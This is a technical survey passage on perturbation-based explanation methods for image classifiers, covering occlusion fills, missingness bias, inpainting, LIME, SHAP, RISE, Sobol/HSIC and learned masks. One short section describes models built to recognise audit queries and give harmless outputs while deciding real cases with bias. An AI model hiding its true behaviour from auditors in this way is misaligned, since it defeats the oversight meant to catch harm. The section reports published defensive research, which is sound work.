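Grey and black are popular fill colours partly because people regard them as neutral. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested networks whose preprocessing turns the average colour of the training images into zero, so a patch of that colour adds nothing to the first filters' output. But the patch still has edges, and the constants that later layers add still affect the result. A grey square also changes an overcast sky much less than a green lawn, so two background regions that matter equally little to the network can get different scores.

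*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an extension of Zeiler and Fergus's method that covers regions with random pixel values instead of grey. The patch is no longer flat, but it can still affect the network's response, because filters that detect fine texture may respond more strongly to it than to the original content.

Blur has the opposite weakness. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. If the network can too, blurring a region it relies on may barely change the output.

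### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied how the replacement itself changes a network's predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first.

Jain and colleagues blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50. They compared it with a vision transformer, a network that turns each patch into a separate unit called a token and labels its position. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they could leave out the tokens for the removed patches instead of replacing them.

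In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a flatworm in the full photograph but changed its answer whichever patches were removed. The new labels were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the remaining pixels. On a larger scale, with half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions also shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter of the image missing, ResNet-50's new labels already had little to do with the original ones, while the transformer usually kept its label or chose a related one.

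Changing the colour did not help much. The average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Other CNNs, including VGG-16 and Inception v3, had the same problem. ResNet-50 also had it when the team removed superpixels (small connected patches of similar colour and texture) instead of squares. Very large squares caused less bias.

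Dropping tokens accounted for only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer too, it was still much less biased than ResNet-50, though more biased than when they dropped the tokens.

These tests are harsher than ordinary occlusion. A single 32-pixel square covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image and doesn't look much like a crossword, so the bias in a sliding-patch map is probably smaller. If every square lowered the output by the same amount, the bias would not change the ranking of regions. The bias is a bigger problem for methods that hide many regions at once, such as LIME. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, and the maps for different colours agreed on the most important regions only slightly more than randomly generated maps did.

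One remedy is to train the network on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. But as with the networks rebuilt for CAM, the retrained network's maps may not explain the original network's decisions.

Other remedies keep the original weights. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) apply the mask to the feature maps inside the CNN so that it processes only the visible part of the image. They report that this largely reduces the bias, but the method requires access to the network's internals. They also show that a mask's shape can reveal the class. For example, cutting out a giraffe along its outline leaves a giraffe-shaped hole, a problem that a sliding square avoids.

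*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the network's class scores without changing the network itself. This correction alone reduced the bias in the paper's tests, which suggests that much of the bias is a fairly regular shift in the scores. According to the paper, the correction may work less well for some kinds of network.

### Filling the gap with generated content

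A generative model can fill a hidden region with content that matches the rest of the photograph, a technique called inpainting. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues compared three simple replacements with three that use the visible pixels: an average of nearby pixels and two trained networks, a variational autoencoder and the more powerful CA-GAN.

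They first hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, which should leave the objects recognisable. A ResNet gave the correct class a much higher probability when either trained network filled the gaps than when they were filled with the average colour, blur or noise. This is good evidence that generated content disturbs a CNN less than these simpler fills.

They then made heat maps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by searching each one for a small region that preserves the class. For the crop score in the table, the smallest box around the highlighted pixels is enlarged to full size and classified by the network. The score is better when the box is small and the network is still confident. The localisation error is the share of boxes that fail to match the marked object. Lower is better for both.

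| Replacement | Crop score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Fixed box in the centre of the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |

CA-GAN clearly had the best crop score and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that a map of the few pixels a network needs shouldn't be expected to fill a box drawn around the whole object. The comparison with the fixed box is more awkward, because that box ignores both the photograph and the network, yet only CA-GAN beat its crop score and only the average of nearby pixels beat its localisation error.

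In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added an inpainter to three existing methods. They report that, on both ImageNet and a collection of photographs of places, this made the altered images more plausible, improved results on three accuracy measures and made the methods less sensitive to their settings.

Later papers differ on how far this solves the problem. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that inpainted images stay close to those the network was trained on and give more faithful explanations than crude masking. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also uses inpainting, with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but had to work around several limits. The generator cannot draw some of ImageNet's finely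 distinguished classes and handles scattered single pixels poorly. When told to change an image's class by filling more than half of the image, it often just added another object.

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to study models that describe images in words. It raises two further concerns about using a generator to fill the gap. The generator adds content that its training makes likely, so the measured change may partly reflect the generator. It may also alter pixels outside the gap. The paper repeated its analysis with a very different inpainter, and its main result held. The same check would be useful for heat maps, although two inpainters could agree because they share a fault.

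Inpainting can put back the evidence that was covered, and a better generator cannot fix this. Prediction difference analysis has the same problem. If a dog's head is covered but its body is left visible, a good inpainter will probably draw another dog's head. The network's output may then hardly change, and the map will mark the head as unimportant even if the network relied on it. Filling the region with grey would remove the head but make the image unnatural. Generated content is therefore suited to measuring what a region adds to its surroundings, while a plain fill comes closer to measuring the effect of removing the region's evidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds no agreement on the best way to erase image information. It describes inpainting and blur as good candidates, but notes that the choice of inpainter or type of blur can cause new problems.

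### Repeated and combined evidence

Even with a perfect replacement, covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears more than once. In the earlier picture of several dogs, covering one dog leaves the others in view, so every dog can get a score near zero.

Gu and Tresp measured this effect in a photograph of two zebras. They made three altered versions, one without a zebra's head and two without different parts of a body, and tested them on five CNNs. The probability of "zebra" fell by at most 0.0094, in DenseNet, and in several cases it rose slightly. They reached the same conclusion when they filled the gaps with noise. Using class scores instead of probabilities helped with some of the networks, but not with Inception v3 or ResNet.

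The resulting map can be misleading as well as faint. In a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis also highlighted the grass. Gu and Tresp suggest that covering part of the tiger changed the CNN's output little because the rest was still visible, so small drops from covering the background stood out.

An alternative to covering regions is to show the network one patch at a time, enlarged to full size, and check whether it still recognises the class. If an image contains two zebras, this can identify either one as evidence for the class without the other. However, it tests whether a patch is sufficient for recognition, not whether it is necessary, and it works only if the network can recognise an enlarged fragment.

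Evidence that works only in combination causes the opposite error. If a network adds 10 to its class score only when the image contains both a wheel and a headlight, covering either one removes all 10. The map then assigns 10 to each, or 20 in total, although together they added only 10 to the score.

Covering regions together would reveal both cases, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The 625 squares in the earlier example form 195,000 pairs, and repeated evidence may appear in three or more places. A practical alternative is to test a random sample of combinations.

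Pihlgren and Främling compared covering one segment at a time with covering random combinations of segments, using three CNNs and 1,000 ImageNet photographs divided into about 49 segments each. Their score is higher when hiding the least important pixels preserves the output and hiding the most important ones destroys it. Covering one segment at a time scored 13.3, while 4,000 or 8,000 random combinations scored between 24.0 and 25.8, depending on the formula that turned the results into a map. Much of that advantage came from the extra passes. With 50 random combinations, which take about as many passes as covering each segment once, the score was 16.0 for two of the formulas and 6.8 for the two that fit a linear model.

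## Hiding many regions at random: LIME, SHAP and RISE

Covering one region at a time misses evidence that appears twice and overcounts evidence that works only in combination. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE hide random combinations of regions instead. They differ mainly in how they turn the network's outputs into one value per region.

A small example makes the differences easy to follow. A photograph of a dog on grass has three regions: the head, the body and the grass. The network's output for "dog" depends on which of them are visible:

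| Visible regions | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither head nor body | 0 |
| Body | 0.2 |
| Head | 0.6 |
| Head and body | 0.9 |

The grass makes no difference, so these four rows account for all eight combinations. Covering one region at a time gives the head 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the body 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the grass 0.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that a person can read. For an image, it works as follows:

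1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the photograph, and in each copy replace a random selection of superpixels with a flat colour.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the output for the class.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible.
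6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

For step 5, let yᵢ be the output for copy i, πᵢ the copy's weight, and zᵢⱼ a number that is 1 if superpixel j is visible in that copy and 0 if it is not. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part is the weighted squared error of the linear model, and the second penalizes large coefficients. LIME's standard software uses this version. Ribeiro and colleagues originally selected a fixed number of superpixels and then fitted the model to those alone.

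With all eight copies of the dog photograph, equal weights and λ = 0, each coefficient is the average output when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The coefficient is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 for the head, 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 for the body and 0 for the grass.

Hiding many regions at random also solves the problem of repeated evidence. If a photograph contains two dogs and either one is enough for an output of 1, covering one dog at a time gives each a value of 0. LIME with equal weights gives each dog 0.5, because some copies hide the other dog.

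Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph for which Inception's top labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels LIME selected for "electric guitar" included its fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation took about 10 minutes.

The LIME paper also tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier. The classifier was deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a large, simple fault. However, the study did not compare LIME with any other kind of map, and a fault spread over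 many small cues would be harder to find.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of the method. Superpixels cannot represent some reasons for a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. A linear model may also fit the network's outputs badly, but users can check this by measuring the fit on the altered copies.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

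Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed the standard LIME software mathematically. By default, it makes 1,000 copies of the image and hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, filling hidden superpixels with their average colour. They prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and give a formula for those values.

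The formula is complicated because of the weights in step 4, which depend only on the share t of superpixels that a copy hides:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

The kernel width ν controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as more superpixels are hidden. At the default of 0.25, a copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden has 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden has 0.02.

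If the kernel is very wide, all weights are close to 1, and the coefficient of superpixel j approaches

βⱼ = 2 (E[y | j visible] − E[y])

where E stands for the average over random copies. This equals the difference between two averages in the dog example. A very narrow kernel does the opposite and leaves only the complete photograph and the copies with one superpixel missing, so that LIME gives the same values as covering one region at a time. The default width lies between the two. In the dog example, it gives the head about 0.68 and the body about 0.28.

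In practice, LIME cannot get close to the narrow-kernel result, because random copies almost never keep nearly all of the superpixels. One photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui's paper has 72 superpixels. About 95% of its random copies would hide between 28 and 44 of them, and their weights would range only from 0.68 to 0.32. The "local" in LIME's name is misleading, since the linear model mostly describes how the network responds to photographs with about half of their superpixels replaced. Missingness bias is strong when that much of an image is hidden, so the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

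The default replacement causes a different problem. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that for a linear model with a fixed weight wᵤ for each pixel value xᵤ, the coefficient is exactly

βⱼ = Σᵤ wᵤ (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the pixels in superpixel j and x̄ᵤ is the replacement value. This is reassuring because it is each superpixel's true contribution compared with the replacement, whatever the kernel width. But a superpixel that already resembles its replacement gets a value near zero, even if the model relies on it. Superpixels group pixels of similar colour, so replacing one with its average colour may change very little. If a network uses plain blue sky to recognise a balloon, LIME's default settings could easily miss it.

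### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph give different coefficients. If all copies are weighted equally, the typical random error of a coefficient is about 2σ/√n, where n is the number of copies and σ is the typical size of the linear model's errors in predicting the outputs.

If σ is 0.3, the error is about 0.06 with 100 copies and 0.02 with 1,000. Both are small compared with the head's coefficient of 0.65, but in a real photograph 70 superpixels may share the effect. If two superpixels have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, LIME will rank them in the wrong order in roughly a third of runs, even with 1,000 copies. Software usually highlights only the top five superpixels, so small errors can change which ones appear.

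With 49 superpixels, the linear model has 50 unknown numbers, so 50 copies of the image barely determine them. This probably explains why the two linear methods in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison did badly with 50 random combinations but not with thousands.

Garreau and Mardaoui's proof also gives a number of copies that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy. The required number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. It also grows exponentially as the kernel narrows. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, ordinary photographs may need far fewer copies. Running LIME several times and comparing the results is a more practical check.

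### How superpixels shape the result

LIME's standard software divides the photograph into regions using quickshift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. The region boundaries therefore depend on the photograph, not the network, and may cut through a pattern that the network treats as a unit.

Garreau and Mardaoui calculated LIME's coefficients for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for two superpixels, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for four. Their experiments on a handwritten digit closely matched these values.

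The same evidence can thus look strong or weak depending on where the superpixel boundaries fall. With four superpixels, the coefficients add up to 0.5, although the shape produces the whole output of 1. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as one that contains nearly all of it, because hiding either switches the detector off.

Larger superpixels reduce this splitting and need fewer copies, but they mix relevant pixels with irrelevant ones. No size suits every photograph, because a network may use a small eye in one and a large patch of fur in another.

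### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if it uses different weights. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. If an image's regions all start hidden and are revealed one at a time, a region's marginal contribution is the change in output when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders.

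In the dog example, the head comes before the body in half of the orders and adds 0.6. In the other half it comes after the body and adds 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.65. The body gets 0.25 and the grass 0, and the three values add up to the full output of 0.9.

In general, let v(T) be the output when only the regions in the set T are visible, d the number of regions, and |T| the number of regions in T. The Shapley value of region j is

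φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T with j) − v(T) ]

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in T come before j. With 50 regions, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, far too many to test.

Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits the same linear model as LIME, but with λ = 0 and a weight that depends on the number s of visible regions:

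π(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of d. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on the fully hidden image and the complete image. The coefficients must then add up to the difference between the network's outputs for those two images.

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies with very few or very many visible regions. With 72 regions, the copies that show exactly one region have a combined weight of 1, as do the copies that hide exactly one, while the copies that show 36 have a combined weight of only 0.05. LIME's weights fall steadily as more regions are hidden, so it gives almost no weight to nearly empty images.

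LIME and SHAP can therefore disagree. If the output is 1 only when three regions are all visible, LIME with equal weights gives each region a coefficient of 0.25, and its linear model predicts 0.5 for the complete photograph. The Shapley values are ⅓ each and add up to the correct output of 1.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only values of this additive kind with three properties. The values add up to the output, a region that is absent from the input gets a value of zero, and a region's value never falls when a change to the model increases or preserves its contribution. LIME's usual weights can violate the first or third property.

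These properties make Shapley values a sensible way to divide an output, but they do not define what it means for a region to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define absence by averaging over a region's likely contents, as in prediction difference analysis. To simplify this, they assume that regions are independent and that the model is linear, which lets them replace an absent region with a fixed value. Neither assumption holds for photographs. Sarpong and Commey write that how absence is defined is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values.

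A Shapley value also does not show whether a region is necessary or sufficient. Two dogs each get a value of 0.5 if either one is enough for an output of 1, and also if both are required. Hiding one dog would leave the output unchanged in the first case and reduce it to 0 in the second. LIME with equal weights gives the same values, so it has the same limitation.

### RISE

RISE, or "randomized input sampling for explanation", uses neither superpixels nor regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the photograph by thousands of random masks and average the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class's output high. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they make each mask in three steps:

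1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and fades gradually into its neighbours.
3. Cut out an area of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.

The smooth edges avoid adding sharp outlines to the photograph. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks. It also avoids the speckled patterns that masking each pixel independently would produce, which can change a network's output on their own. The random position varies where the cell boundaries fall.

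If Mᵢ(p) is the value of mask i at pixel p, and f(x · Mᵢ) is the network's output for the masked photograph, the value of pixel p is

R(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(x · Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p)

Here N is the number of masks and E[M] is their average value, which is 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

A region that the network ignores still gets a value above zero. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, when masks contain only zeros and ones, a pixel's value is the average output over the masks in which it is visible. In the dog example, this gives 0.75 for the head, 0.55 for the body and 0.425 for the grass. The grass doesn't affect the output, so its value is the average output over all masks.

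Subtracting this average from each value and doubling the result gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0, the same as LIME with equal weights. RISE therefore ranks these regions in the same order as LIME, but only the differences between values in its map are meaningful. Even a region that lowers the output gets a positive value, though a smaller one than the grass.

The offset also adds noise, because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, while the actual number varies. With 4,000 masks of zeros and ones, the actual number would typically differ from the expected one by about 1.6%, making some background pixels slightly brighter than others for reasons unrelated to the network. Dividing by the actual number would remove this part of the noise. Petsiuk and colleagues report that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size, and attribute this to the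 limited number of masks.

Even so, RISE performed well in the paper's tests. ResNet-50 found both sheep and a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep, and RISE's map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the brightest pixel in RISE's map fell inside the object's box 87.3% of the time for VGG-16, compared with 80.0% for the best method that used the network's internals. On ResNet-50, RISE reached 88.9% and CAM 90.6%. RISE also beat LIME on the paper's two new measures, insertion and deletion, which track the output as the highest-ranked pixels are restored or removed. However, LIME had only 1,000 copies per photograph, a quarter or an eighth as many as RISE, so the comparison does not show which method is better with the same number of queries.

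### Sobol and HSIC: fewer queries

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measured how slowly RISE's maps converge. They made maps for 500 ImageNet photographs with increasing numbers of masks and compared each with a map made from 10,000 masks. With 7,000 masks, the rank correlation was only 0.73.

Their alternative uses Sobol indices, which physicists and economists use to find which inputs cause most of the variation in a model's output. Masking regions at random makes the network's output vary. A region's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that it explains by itself. Its total index also includes the share from all its interactions with other regions.

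In the photograph where either of two dogs is enough, each dog has a first-order index of ⅓ if the masks hide each dog half the time. The remaining ⅓ comes from their interaction, so each dog's total index is ⅔. A large gap between the two indices shows that a region's effect depends on what else is visible, which neither LIME nor RISE reveals.

To estimate the total index, the method changes only one region's mask value and records the squared change in output. It averages this over N masks and divides by twice the variance of the output. The full procedure needs N(d + 2) forward passes for d regions. Fel and colleagues used 32 masks and an 11 by 11 grid, which makes 32 × 123 = 3,936 passes, about half as many as RISE. On the 7 by 7 grid they used to compare the two methods, the rank correlation with the 10,000-pass map was 0.80 after 1,000 passes and 0.97 after 7,000.

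Variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the class's output can get as high an index as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore tested a version that covers each region once and takes the sign from the change in output. On photographs with several kinds of object, this version pointed to the right object more often than the original in three of four tests. But on ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object, it did worse than the original in the deletion test on all four networks.

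Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced variance with a general measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It compares every pair of masks and checks two things: whether the region is in the same state in both, and how similar the two outputs are. If the region matters, pairs that agree on the region should tend to have similar outputs. For p masks, the estimate is

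HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

K indicates which pairs of masks treat the region the same way, L measures how similar the CNN's outputs are for each pair, H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

As in LIME and RISE, every mask provides information about every region, so p masks need only p forward passes. Sobol indices need p(d + 2) for a similar error, which is 51 times as many on a 7 by 7 grid. The practical gain is smaller, as the results for ResNet-50 show:

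| Method | Seconds per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.5 | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.1 | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| RISE | 8.4 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | 5.3 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.470 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 1.7 | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.497 |

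HSIC had the best deletion scores and was about as fast as integrated gradients, but RISE was clearly better at insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Someone with access to the network's internals would have less reason to choose HSIC, since Grad-CAM++ beat it on insertion and took about a tenth of the time.

HSIC can also measure the interaction between two regions, by subtracting their separate values from the value for the pair. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose the puma and their other examples because these photographs showed strong interactions, and note that not every photograph does.

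### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, so their results describe its ordinary behaviour only if it treats altered and ordinary inputs alike. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a model that treats them differently. Altered inputs often look unlike real ones, so the model can detect them and give harmless outputs, while making biased decisions about real cases. One test used COMPAS, a collection of criminal-justice records. The attack should also work on photographs, since a copy with half of its superpixels replaced is easy to recognise as altered.

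*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) proposes a defence that looks for outputs that are unusual for their inputs. In its tests, the defence reduced the effect of the attack on several datasets and worked better for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP's altered inputs were more realistic. The paper also recommends limiting the query rate so that the model's owner does not notice the audit. *SHLIME* (2025) continues this work on making the two methods harder to mislead.

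Missingness bias can mislead these methods in a similar way without anyone intending it. More realistic replacements for hidden regions should help with both problems because they introduce fewer artifacts for the network to react to.

### Standing in 2025 and 2026

RISE remains competitive, as the 2025 and 2026 comparisons with gradient methods described earlier showed.

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) tested how consistent maps are when the network changes. The study trained small add-ons to existing image networks to predict how people would rate the authenticity of AI-generated images, with ten versions of each network. It made maps with LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that masks pixels at several scales. Among the networks that predicted authenticity well for the right reasons, maps from different versions of the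 same network were typically similar. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well.

The maps may still be right, because two networks can reach similar predictions from different parts of an image. But a LIME map explains only the network it was made for, so it is weak evidence about how people or other networks judge the same image.

Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions that studies should report with the map. For LIME, this would mean stating the superpixel algorithm, the replacement colour, the number of copies and the kernel width, since changing any of them can change which superpixels rank highest.

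## Searching for the smallest region that decides the output

Search methods look for either the smallest part of an image that keeps the class's output high by itself, or the smallest part whose removal brings the output down. LIME, SHAP and RISE instead give every region a value, without picking out one region and showing that it decides the output. An image with 64 regions has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of them, so every search method needs a way to avoid testing them all.

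### Learning a mask

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi gave every pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two:

x′(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · r(u)

Here r(u) is the replacement, either the average colour or noise. They also used blur, for which the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel. (The paper prints the blur formula with the mask reversed, so that a value of 1 would blur most.)

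Let p(x′) be the probability of the class for the altered image. Fong and Vedaldi describe two "games":

- The deletion game minimises λ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + p(x′), which finds a small necessary region.
- The preservation game minimises λ Σᵤ m(u) − p(x′), which finds a small sufficient region.

The weight λ sets the penalty for each pixel that the mask hides in the first game or keeps in the second. Both games use the target class's probability, and a deletion mask can also lower this probability by raising another class's score.

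The search repeats three steps, 300 times in most of the paper's examples:

1. Apply the current mask and run the altered image through the network.
2. Send the gradient back through the network to the mask, which shows how the objective would change with each mask value.
3. Adjust every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

The finished mask is the heat map. The gradients only steer the adjustments, and the method discards them afterwards.

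The first adjustment is closely related to an ordinary gradient map. If the replacement is black, the derivative of the probability with respect to m(u) is the pixel's gradient multiplied by its value, so a search that starts with the whole image visible begins with gradient × input. The search computes every later gradient on a partly hidden image, so it can find evidence that the first gradient missed.

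Saturation can still stop the search at the start. For the earlier function S = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with two pixels of value 1 and a black replacement, both derivatives are zero when both mask values start at 1, so the mask never changes. If both mask values start at 0.4, the score is 0.8 and both derivatives are 1. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already lowers the output. It blurs the smallest circle in the centre of the image that achieves 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image.

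### Why the mask has to be smooth

A mask with a separate value for every pixel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, enough to form detailed patterns. Some patterns disrupt a CNN without covering any evidence, and optimisation will produce them if they lower the probability with a smaller penalty.

Fong and Vedaldi show two examples from GoogLeNet. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole in place. Both masks lowered the output, as the optimiser was set to do, but neither shows what the network uses in an ordinary photograph. Noise and flat colours allow sharp contrasts, so they made these artefacts easier to create than blur did.

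The full deletion objective therefore has three terms:

λ₁ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σᵤ |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[ p(x′_τ) ]

- The first term is the amount of the image that the mask hides.
- The second adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. With β = 3, a few sharp jumps cost far more than many gentle slopes.
- The third is the class's probability, averaged over copies of the photograph that the method shifts at random by up to 3 pixels. The symbol τ stands for the shift, and the mask stays where it is.

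The random shifts, or jitter, discourage patterns that must line up exactly with the pixels. A swirl that depends on the exact edge of a cup will usually fail when the cup moves by 3 pixels, while a broad patch over the cup still covers most of it. Fong and Vedaldi also use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, which they enlarge eightfold and blur so that the mask cannot contain fine detail.

The method did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties on size and roughness. A smooth mask also cannot show when a network relies on scattered pixels.

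### What the learned masks found

Anyone can check a learned mask by applying it and running the network again. In a photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object separately and found that blurring the spoon lowered the output more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars, which would explain why the network learned to use spoons.

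Excitation back-propagation highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but in a similar check, blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered the probability substantially.

To test whether the masks' effect depended on their exact shape, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, made them binary and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The simplified masks quickly lowered GoogLeNet's output whether the masked region was blurred, filled with noise or replaced with a constant colour, although the masks had been optimised using only blur. This is good evidence that most of the masks identified important regions and not just fragile patterns.

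Across 3,558 pictures of animals from 76 classes, the average mask hid the eyes more strongly than the feet in every class.

### Fixing the area in advance

The result of the deletion game depends on λ₁. At the paper's value of 0.0001, and ignoring smoothness, hiding one more cell of the mask improves the objective only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001. A different value gives a region of a different size, and neither the photograph nor the network determines which is right.

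*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes this trade-off by fixing the area first. The method then searches for the smooth mask that keeps that share of the image, say 10%, and gives the highest output for the class. It enforces the area by sorting the mask values and penalising any difference from a list of zeros followed by the right share of ones. For ten mask values and an area of 30%, the target is seven zeros followed by three ones.

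Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest one that keeps the output above a threshold. The user must still choose the threshold, but "the smallest region that keeps 90% of the output" is easier to interpret than a value of λ₁. Each area requires a separate optimisation.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* tested this method on ResNet-50 with the area set to 10%. The method took 3.3 seconds per image and scored 0.436 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.484 for Grad-CAM++. The paper acknowledges that the test puts the method at a disadvantage, because the score requires a ranking of all pixels, but a 10% mask mainly divides them into two groups.

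### Training a second network to draw the mask

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks, which avoids running a new optimisation for every image. The training objective favours small, smooth masks that keep the class's probability high when only the selected region is visible and lower it when that region is hidden, so it combines the preservation and deletion games. After training, the second network produces a mask in one forward pass, which is fast enough for video.

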